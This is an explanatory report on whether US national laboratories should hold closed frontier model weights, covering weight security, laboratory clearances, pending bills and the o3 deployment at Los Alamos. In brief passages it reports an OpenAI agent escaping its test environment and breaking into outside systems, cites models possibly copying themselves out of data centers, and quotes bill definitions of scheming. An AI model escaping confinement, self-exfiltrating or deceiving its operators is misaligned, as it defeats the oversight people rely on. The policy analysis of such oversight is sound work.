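# National laboratories as custodians of closed frontier model weights for government study

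## Model weights, who holds them, and what the national laboratories are

Under laboratory custody of frontier model weights, a company that has built a powerful AI model and keeps it closed places a copy in a secure US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory so that government scientists can study the model itself. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Outsiders can only send it inputs over a network and read its outputs. When DOE scientists want to study the weights of such a model, someone must decide whether a copy may enter a laboratory.

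The laboratories' scientists matter here because of what they already know. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page lists adversarial testing among the department's tasks, which means deliberately provoking a model to find out what harm it would help with. The page names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks on the power grid. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right, a tester has to know the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified, so few people outside the nuclear weapons program can lawfully do the judging. But the scientists could do much of it over a network without holding the weights, so giving the laboratories a copy needs a separate justification.

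### What weights are, and what a copy gives its holder

A large AI model consists mostly of very big tables of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them through one table after another, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate results are the model's internal activity. During training, a program running on thousands of specialized chips adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. This expensive process produces a set of files. The code that runs the files is short by comparison, so a person who copies both has nearly the whole product.

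Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, but a model with a trillion weights would take up about one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight, another common format. A pocket-sized drive can hold that much, and a network connection of one gigabit per second can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours. Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, but far less than training it. Six AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold a terabyte of weights, and a single server often has eight chips.

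A developer can't recall stolen model weights, or make them useless the way changing a password makes a stolen one useless. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed to two losses beyond the intellectual property. The thief can remove the safety training added before release, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. A company can't cut off access to a copy on somebody else's machine as it could by closing a customer's account. Newer models will eventually make the stolen one less valuable, but the owner has little control over how soon.

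People ordinarily use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program calls another. The user sends inputs to a model on the developer's machines and receives its outputs, and the developer can log, filter or refuse each request or cut the user off. Weight access is the ability to read, run and modify the weights and to record the model's internal activity. For example, a scientist might suspect that a model has more knowledge about making a nerve agent than its answers reveal. Over an API, she can ask in many different wordings and check whether any of them draws out the information. With the weights, she can also record the model's internal activity while it refuses, or retrain it briefly until it stops refusing and then ask again. A thief who wanted help making a nerve agent would do the same retraining, so the access that makes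 the study more informative also makes a stolen copy dangerous.

### Who already holds closed weights

A custodian is an organization that holds a usable copy of the weights and is responsible for its security. The developer is the first custodian of its own model. The weights sit mainly in data centers, although Thiergart said in May 2025 that some developers still kept copies on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected to become less common. Developers also rent much of their computing from cloud providers, and Microsoft and Amazon sell customers the use of other companies' closed models from their own data centers. A cloud provider is a custodian in the full sense only if its staff could obtain a copy that runs, rather than just an encrypted one without the key. Government networks also hold some closed weights, including those of OpenAI models that run on a classified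 supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A new copy at a DOE laboratory would therefore add one more custodian to the several that already exist.

Each custodian adds its own risk from insiders, people with authorized access who steal, leak or mishandle what they can reach. Locks and firewalls do little to stop them. Thiergart would widen the term to include AI models, since a capable model running inside a data center might try to copy itself out or take over equipment. This risk applies to anyone who runs the weights, including a laboratory.

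Not all developer employees with access to model weights are US citizens. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes foreign employees in sensitive roles who work with unreleased models, weights and source code. It also reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release two of its Claude models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff, until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Thiergart thought that the companies could not replace their non-citizen technical staff and that US clearance procedures were too slow for them, though she described her staffing figures as informal.

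The laboratories also train and share model weights of their own. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports on a prototype language model named Chandler, which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained jointly without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data. Software then sent only the updated weights between the sites and averaged them, and the next round of training began from the average. A memorandum of understanding covers the transfers. This is modest evidence that the laboratories can agree on rules for handling weights, because Chandler belongs to them and no company would lose anything if it were stolen. The researchers are still working on how to keep the model from memorizing its training data, a problem that would also matter for a model borrowed from a company. If scientists trained a company's model further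 on classified data, the altered weights might contain some of that data, and the government could hardly return them to the company.

### The seventeen laboratories and the firms that run them

The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, which its *Office of Science Laboratories* page sorts by the part of the department they belong to. The ten open-science laboratories belong to the Office of Science, which funds basic research in fields such as physics and materials. The three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main sites are in New Mexico and California. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that oversees the nuclear weapons program. The remaining four work mostly on energy and environmental cleanup.

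The government owns the sites of all 17 national laboratories, but at 16 of them a contractor employs the staff under a Department of Energy management and operating contract. Federal employees run the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, lists the operator and federally funded research spending of each of the 16 contractor-run laboratories. Eight of them spent more than $1 billion each in fiscal year 2024.

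| Laboratory | Part of DOE | Operator | Federal R&D spending, FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | $4.58 billion |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | $3.92 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.19 billion |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | $2.09 billion |
| Idaho | Office of Nuclear Energy | Battelle Energy Alliance | $1.59 billion |
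| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | $1.59 billion |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | $1.14 billion |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | $1.08 billion |

The three weapons laboratories account for about half of what the 16 spent.

Under the contract structure, a contractor's employees would handle a developer's weights, and federal officials would supervise indirectly. Federal purchasing rules address part of this difficulty. Gallo explains that a research center of this type may receive sensitive and proprietary data from the government's suppliers, beyond what an ordinary contractor would see. In exchange, it must work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its activities fully to the agency that sponsors it. It may not use its privileged access to compete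 with private firms for federal research contracts, but this ban does not extend to the contractor's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. Because the laboratory must disclose its activities fully to DOE, a developer that gives it access to a model should assume that DOE has access too.

Operators can also change. The first contract for such a center runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time, so a custody agreement could outlast the tenure of the operator that signed it. In practice, these arrangements tend to last, and Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964. DOE oversees each laboratory through the part of the department it belongs to. For instance, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories* page, the Office of Science evaluates its ten contractors every year, and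 the results help set their fees and can earn them extra years on the contract.

### The classified side and the open side

Whether the weights would enter a laboratory's classified side or its open side matters more than which laboratory it is. The classified side consists of the buildings, networks and people that the government has approved for classified information, and the open side is everything else. Weapons laboratories have both, and many of their scientists publish ordinary research. Some open-science laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, also do classified work, while others do none. "A copy at Livermore" could mean a copy behind several layers of federal security or one on an office network with an internet connection.

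Classified information has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to an overview that the Department of Energy (DOE, 2022) prepared for applicants. DOE also has its own category, Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the materials for them. To see classified information at DOE, a person needs an access authorization, the department's version of a security clearance. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the main difference from other agencies' clearances is that DOE's allows access to Restricted Data. The authorization has two grades, the L and the higher Q, which makes its holder eligible for Restricted Data up to Top Secret. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold either.

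A Q clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the person still needs an official reason to see a given item. A company's model weights are a trade secret and are not classified by default, so the clearance system protects them only once somebody puts them on a classified network or decides to classify them. On the unclassified side of a laboratory, they would have whatever protection the laboratory and the developer had agreed on.

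Classified networks usually sit behind an air gap, the physical separation of a computer network from outside networks. With no cable or radio link to the internet, a thief abroad cannot simply log in; someone has to carry data across or tamper with equipment before it arrives. Thiergart lists air-gapping among the measures that might be required at the highest of the research organization RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the strongest states. Even with an air gap, a classified network can have many users at many sites, and a commercial partner. NNSA (2026) announced on June 30 the first cloud authorized across its whole enterprise to process Secret Restricted Data. It built the system with Amazon Web Services and intends the cloud to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites for engineering, simulation and data analysis, along with its first AI work under the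 Genesis Mission, a presidential program to apply AI to science.

The open side exists partly for outside researchers. Many laboratories run user facilities, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources, where visitors from universities and companies conduct their own experiments. Ambrose (2024), in *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia*, cites a Senate committee's count of around 40,000 foreign users of the laboratories in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them citizens of China or Russia, and presumes that many came for the user facilities. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter by Tom Cotton and Mike Lee gives DOE's figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 longer research assignments and 2,100 employees, plus more than 5,000 uses of the user facilities, some of them remote. The categories may overlap, and the last counts uses rather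 than people. The senators see these numbers as evidence of systemic exposure. The numbers alone can't settle that because they don't show what any of these people could access, and the senators have asked DOE for that information.

Screening such visitors is partly a job for counterintelligence, which detects and stops foreign intelligence services, including their attempts to recruit staff. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated March 31, sets the rules. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the weapons laboratories, except in areas open to the general public, unless the Secretary of Energy or the head of NNSA grants a waiver and certifies to Congress that the visit serves national security. Elsewhere, nationals of the countries DOE is most concerned about must pass a check of government records before they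 start. Work on restricted technologies triggers a further review, but researchers who use many of the non-NNSA facilities under a user agreement are exempt from it. At Berkeley Lab, an open-science laboratory in California, a visitor from a country that is not on DOE's sensitive list needs a request on file but no DOE approval.

The order bars nationals of sensitive countries from directly supervising a contractor employee who holds a clearance, unless a senior DOE official waives the rule. This restriction suggests that cleared and foreign staff sometimes work in the same groups.

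The ban at the weapons laboratories comes from a defense law. MeriTalk noted that no equivalent law covers the other laboratories, though some in Congress want one. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) describes the GATE Act, which was still a bill in mid-August. It would bar citizens of the same four countries and of Cuba from all 17 laboratories unless DOE and the FBI cleared them. The bill would change little for a model on a classified network, which those visitors already cannot access, but it would matter more for a copy on an unclassified one.

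## Proposals and laws for government study of closed models

No federal law requires developers to give the government access to a closed model before releasing it, and those that give access today do so by agreement. Bills from several members of Congress would make access compulsory. The bills would send the model to different agencies, and some leave unclear whether "access" means a copy of the weights or only an API connection. This matters to a DOE laboratory because it would become a custodian only if it received a copy.

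### The case for the Department of Energy

Joe Manchin, then a senator from West Virginia, made the case for DOE before the current bills existed. His 2024 Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, drew on the department's existing staff and computers. Its findings cite more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the 17 laboratories, and an NNSA computing program with both classified and unclassified machines. A new agency would have to hire such people, wait for their clearances and build the computers.

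The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because scientists cleared to judge a model's answers already work at the laboratories. It is weaker for other risks, such as computer attacks, on which the National Security Agency (NSA) has its own experts. The figure of 40,000 covers laboratory scientists in general, so it is a poor guide to how many could analyze a language model's internal activity.

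### Bills that would compel access

The proposal closest to laboratory custody is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, covering any system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, so the threshold could easily fall behind the technology.

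The bill would require developers to take part in the program and to supply, on request, whatever it needs. The Secretary could ask for the model's code, training data, and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. DOE would therefore hold the weights whenever the Secretary asked for them. The bill does not mention the national laboratories, so the Secretary would also decide where the weights went.

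The program would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which are outside a weapons laboratory's expertise. DOE would offer classified testing, use testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, bring in outside assessors where feasible, and give each developer a formal report.

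A developer that refused could not sell the model, release it or otherwise give anyone outside the company access to it. It would also pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. But a developer that had given DOE everything it asked for could release the model whatever the test results, because the bill sets no standard that a model must pass.

The duty to cooperate applies whether or not a model has been released, and it extends to companies that have taken steps to start a training run. DOE could therefore probably request a model that a company was still using only internally. That might matter because a law that applied only shortly before release would not cover an internal prototype like the one involved in a July 2026 incident. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent under evaluation used two of the company's models, one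 an advanced internal prototype, to escape its test environment and break into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face.

S. 2938 does not require DOE to keep developers' materials confidential, store them to a security standard, or return or delete them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill has no provision for what would then happen to the weights. DOE would also have to draw up options for government oversight, including possible nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape their control) seemed likely to arise. That could reasonably make companies hesitate to give DOE their weights.

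A U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would send frontier model weights to the NSA. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the files and software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), advised companies to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets," which suggests that it too expected the NSA to receive a copy. The firm described the two main bills in Warner's legislative package as together imposing the first federal mandate for access before release.

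The bill covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work out how to measure that. This definition would stay useful longer than a compute threshold, which the bill does not include, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model qualified. King & Spalding point out that the government could examine the model but would have no power to block it, and that the bill has no provision for tests that run past the 21 days.

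A developer that ignored the rule would get a notice and have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA would run a secure test-bed for trying out models and open it to other federal agencies that paid the cost. DOE scientists could then study a model there without a laboratory holding it. Companies that run critical infrastructure could use the test-bed too. Each additional group of users would add people who could misuse their access, and the bill's main protection is a limit on what researchers may publish.

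The third compulsory bill, the ATOMIC Act, concerns only nuclear risks. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. House, 2026). NNSA, acting through the Secretary of Energy, would set up a program for the national laboratories to test advanced models. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model giving help that would likely be used to make a nuclear weapon unlawfully, producing Restricted Data, or scheming about nuclear weapons or facilities. A test that drew out Restricted Data would leave a classified transcript, so the laboratory would need to do that work on its classified side.

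The ATOMIC Act applies to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), an announcement from Jacobs's office. These developers would provide "secure access and technical information," and the bill would protect their trade secrets. *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a report from the Utah radio station KDXU, describes this access as a requirement.

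In their account of the ATOMIC Act, the sponsors do not specify whether secure access means giving a laboratory a copy of the weights. A laboratory would have secure access whether it held the weights on a classified network or sent questions over a protected line to a model that stayed at the company. The sponsors mostly describe tests that would work either way, so it is safer to count the bill as a proposal for laboratory testing than as one for laboratory custody.

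The bill's supporters also differ on what it is for. Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails." Andrew Caprio, who handles military legislation for Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill was for research and put no guardrails on the companies, and he left the question of guardrails for later. Caprio's description may reassure developers, but a laboratory would still report any alarming findings to Congress, which would receive findings within a year and annual updates for the program's seven years.

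### Access by agreement

The Trump administration has so far preferred to ask developers for access rather than require it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well models perform cyber operations. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

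The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. It provides for appropriate protection of a developer's secrets but creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would want the protections in a contract. The order does not define "access", so a developer could satisfy it with an API connection, but it would not prevent a developer from voluntarily providing weights.

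The order gives DOE no named role. It assigns the job to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with NIST and White House officials. A phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate" could allow DOE to take part, but a laboratory could not use the order to demand a covered model. These agencies suit an order about cyberattacks, but the process would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if it was very good at nuclear engineering.

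The framework was due on August 1. According to Semafor, the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. People familiar with the plan had told Politico that it would cover only the most advanced US models. On August 4, Sen. Mark Warner's office announced a letter from him and four other Democratic senators questioning the standards for judging a model's risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Semafor's writer was less concerned, arguing that the government had good reason to keep quiet about offensive cyber capabilities and that nobody yet knew how to certify a model as safe. Without the details, the public can't tell whether any developer has agreed to hand over weights or whether the laboratories take part.

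The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has separate agreements with five developers that allow classified testing. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST would receive access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same brief notes that those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies. In classified testing, testers can include detailed weapons information in their questions, and developers need not give anyone the weights.

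The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give the laboratories a formal place in this voluntary system. Its testbed clause would give DOE and the Commerce Department a year to set up a joint program for testing AI systems, to which developers could volunteer their models. The program would give priority to finding security weaknesses and could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary. Its subjects would include autonomous cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and dangers to energy systems.

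The draft protects what companies contribute more carefully than S. 2938 does. Only the contributing company and the program's staff could see information the company had marked confidential, and that information would be exempt from public-records requests. The draft has no provision for deleting a model after a test. In a separate section, it asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report within a year on whether existing security adequately protects the weights of highly capable models. Congress would benefit from having that report before sending weights to any new host.

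The table sets out the main terms. "Not specified" means that neither the proposal nor its sponsors' public account settles the point.

| Proposal | Who would hold the weights? | May the developer refuse? | What may the government study? | For how long? | What protects the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | DOE, if the Secretary asks for them | No | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, scheming, civil liberties and the economy | Seven-year program; no deadline for deleting a model | No specific protections |
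| S. 5061 | NSA | No | Risks to national security, the economy, public health and safety | From at least 21 days before release; no end date | Limits on what researchers publish |
| ATOMIC Act | Not specified; the laboratories get "secure access" | No | Nuclear risks | Seven-year program | Protection of trade secrets |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not specified | Yes | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms |
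| CAISI agreements | Not specified | Yes | Major new models, including in classified tests | Before and after release | The terms of each agreement |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not specified; testing could take place at the laboratories | Yes | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and energy risks | Seven-year program | Restricted access and an exemption from public-records requests |

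### What DOE can do without a new law

A 2024 memorandum from President Biden told DOE to develop tests of whether AI models could increase nuclear and radiological risks. President Trump issued his own guidance, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on June 5, 2026. According to a Congressional Research Service brief, the new memorandum has the Secretary of Energy work with industry, alongside defense and intelligence officials, on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and research. The brief does not say whether the 2024 testing duty is still in force. The new memorandum seems to give DOE a reason to cooperate with developers, but the brief mentions no power to demand their models.

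A spending rule limits what the weapons laboratories could do with a model. The U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, which Congress enacted in December 2025, allows NNSA to spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. Those missions easily include studying whether a company's model could help make a nuclear weapon, but not studying its effect on the labor market, and a study of its general hacking ability would be hard to justify.

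AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes two ways around the limit. Other parts of DOE may still set up national security AI programs, and outside organizations may use NNSA's resources if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with its nuclear work. The ATOMIC Act would therefore be consistent with the rule. S. 2938 covers much more and authorizes no money, so a weapons laboratory would need another source of funds for most of it. The Great American AI Act draft could provide those funds. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and generally have NIST pay for the use of DOE's computers and experts.

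### Whether to compel developers

A voluntary system covers only developers that agree to take part, and those with something worrying to hide have the most reason to decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that the executive order could leave gaps if major developers opt out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, calls for a legal duty to test to be in place before more models can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Only a few known models can do so now.

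Although access is voluntary under the order, developers may find it hard to refuse. The Commerce Department's licensing demand, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, came in the same month as the order. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill for export licenses and contracts might hesitate to turn down a request for access. This informal pressure may produce more cooperation than the order alone would, but it gives companies fewer safeguards than a good statute could, because no law limits what officials may ask for.

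Opponents of compulsion worry that it would slow American companies down. The executive order reflects this view, citing the absence of "overly burdensome regulation" as one reason for the country's lead in AI. Developers have mostly supported lighter duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and plan to limit risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Disclosure is a much lighter duty than handing over weights, and he was not endorsing S. 2938. Leading AI companies have also proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding.

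The cost argument is not very convincing for copying files that already exist. Staff would have to prepare the transfer and answer questions, but this would cost little compared with training the model. Security is a better objection. A developer that volunteers its weights can refuse to send them until it is satisfied with the building, the network and the people. Under S. 2938, it would have to send them anyway, to a place the Secretary had chosen. The Congressional Research Service cautions that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and a usable copy of the weights would attract them more. Congress could reduce the problem by writing a security standard into the law and making DOE meet it before asking developers for anything.

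A compulsory law would also miss some developers. An overseas company could ignore it if it did no business in the United States, and a small one might stay below the thresholds. Caprio responded, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, that smaller developers build on the answers of larger models, so testing the large ones would in effect test the rest. That is too optimistic, because a model trained on another model's answers may pick up its abilities without its safeguards, and a laboratory would have to test it separately to find out.

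The fines might not deter a large company. At the minimum rates, a full year of violations would cost $36.5 million under Warner's bill and $365 million under S. 2938, while the ATOMIC Act applies to companies that have invested at least $2 billion. The deployment ban in S. 2938 is the stronger threat because it would prevent a company from selling its model.

Congress could require testing without requiring government custody of the weights, although the two are often debated as one decision. It could make every large developer give DOE testers access to its models over a secure connection and leave the weights where they are. The laboratories could then request a copy only after showing that a particular study needed one. None of the current bills takes this approach, although the ATOMIC Act might turn out to be close.

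### The bills after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that they hold at least a 259–173 margin in the House and a 56–44 margin in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to help write bills.

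The existing bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley introduced it. AIP's tracking page for Warner's bill, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors, and King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass this session in its current form. Lawmakers could in principle still add one of these proposals to the annual defense bill, but the AI provisions they were pushing for in November were about chip exports to China.

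The Great American AI Act as a whole never got past the draft stage. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports on their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House's *The Frontier Act* (2026) would count the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident." The testbed clause comes from a different part of the draft. A U.S. Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also lists a testbed program under almost the same heading.

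According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. None of these changes would put weights in a government laboratory.

A compulsory bill would still need Republican votes in the new Congress. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and President Trump could veto a bill that conflicted with his voluntary policy. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Hawley's and Maloy's sponsorship shows that some Republicans are open to the idea, but an override would need many more. For now, a laboratory that wants a closed model's weights has to persuade the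 developer to provide them.

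## OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2025 OpenAI sent Los Alamos the weights of o3, a closed model that was then one of its most capable, and scientists from all three weapons laboratories now use it on a classified supercomputer called Venado. This is the only well-documented public case of a weapons laboratory installing a closed model's weights, and it shows that a developer and a laboratory can agree on a transfer and carry it out. But OpenAI supplied o3 mainly as a tool for the laboratories' own research, rather than for studying the model.

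### From the agreement to a running model

Los Alamos already had its Venado supercomputer when it received OpenAI's model. Staff and partners cut the ribbon on the machine on April 15, 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a general-purpose processor with a chip suited to AI. Each superchip has at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so eleven could hold a one-terabyte model. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but even a model of several terabytes would fit on a small part of Venado.

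Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI announced the agreement on January 30, 2025, at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and Trump administration representatives. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series models work through a problem in steps before answering. Because the plan covered the whole series, OpenAI could deliver a newer model than the one it was selling in January. The company did not explain what Microsoft would do on Venado, a government machine built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If Microsoft's staff handled the weights, OpenAI would have to trust more people with them.

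The weights arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, describes an armed escort and locked metal briefcases. Carrying the files by hand kept them off networks where they could have been intercepted, but the escort protected them only on the way to the laboratory. OpenAI and Los Alamos left the delivery out of their 2025 announcements, so these details depend on Keating's account. He disclosed that Vox's publisher has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

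Delivery took three to four months from the announcement, much longer than the few weeks of early access in Warner's bill and Executive Order 14409. Some of the delay probably came from doing this for the first time, and a second model might arrive faster. But a laboratory that had to negotiate every transfer separately could easily miss the period before release. The o3 delivery did not test whether a laboratory could receive a model before release, because OpenAI had already released o3 to customers in April 2025.

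It is also unclear how long the weights were at Los Alamos before Venado moved to a classified network. In January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would make the move. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it had done so "earlier this year" and that Venado was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on the laboratory's open side, protected by whatever measures OpenAI and Los Alamos had agreed on. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the wider internet, but that description is based on what Keating saw months after the move.

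Moving Venado also cut off several scientific projects that were using the machine. Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for the summer of 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. A laboratory that hosts a model for study would face a smaller version of the same problem. The model might need only a few of a machine's chips, but if the machine had to be on a classified network, people without clearances could no longer use any of it.

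None of these accounts mentions a theft or leak of the Venado copy. That is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because the government might classify an incident on a classified network, and the theft of a copy is easy to miss.

### How the laboratories use o3

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use o3 from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, according to Vox. Presumably most of them cannot copy or alter the weights, so the number of people who could steal the model depends more on how many administrators of Venado can reach the files than on how many scientists use it. In their announcements, OpenAI and Los Alamos did not say how many administrators had that access, or whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights and kept control of the key. If OpenAI kept control of the key, Los Alamos would not be a custodian in the full sense.

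The stated purpose is weapons science and other national security research. Los Alamos gave the aging of plutonium and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" as examples. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help scientists find a high explosive that is less likely to go off when dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so the laboratories rely on computer simulations and data from more than 1,000 earlier tests.

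Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on it. A laboratory that received weights for a short study could delete them when the study ended, but it would have a strong reason to keep them if hundreds of scientists also used the model for their daily work.

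OpenAI kept some influence over this work. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. These researchers matter more on a classified network because OpenAI cannot monitor the model's traffic remotely, as it does for ordinary customers. OpenAI did not say whether its reviewers could veto a project or only comment on it. A veto would be a problem for an independent study, since the developer could block the experiments most likely to embarrass it.

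### Whether anyone studies the weights

None of the public accounts from OpenAI, Los Alamos, NNSA or Vox describes laboratory staff inspecting or modifying o3's weights. Staff may have done so without announcing it, but the case can't be cited as an example of the kind of study that would justify laboratory custody.

Two statements could describe work on o3 itself, but both are ambiguous. Los Alamos mentioned biological guardrails, which could mean testing o3's own safeguards or using o3 to design protections for something else. Vox describes the data from past nuclear tests as training data for AI. Training o3 on those data would change its weights, but Vox does not name the model that Los Alamos trains, and it could be one of the laboratories' own. Sandia Lab News quotes Si Hammond, an NNSA program director, on the need to train and retrain models on classified data, but he was discussing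 Chandler, which the three laboratories built together.

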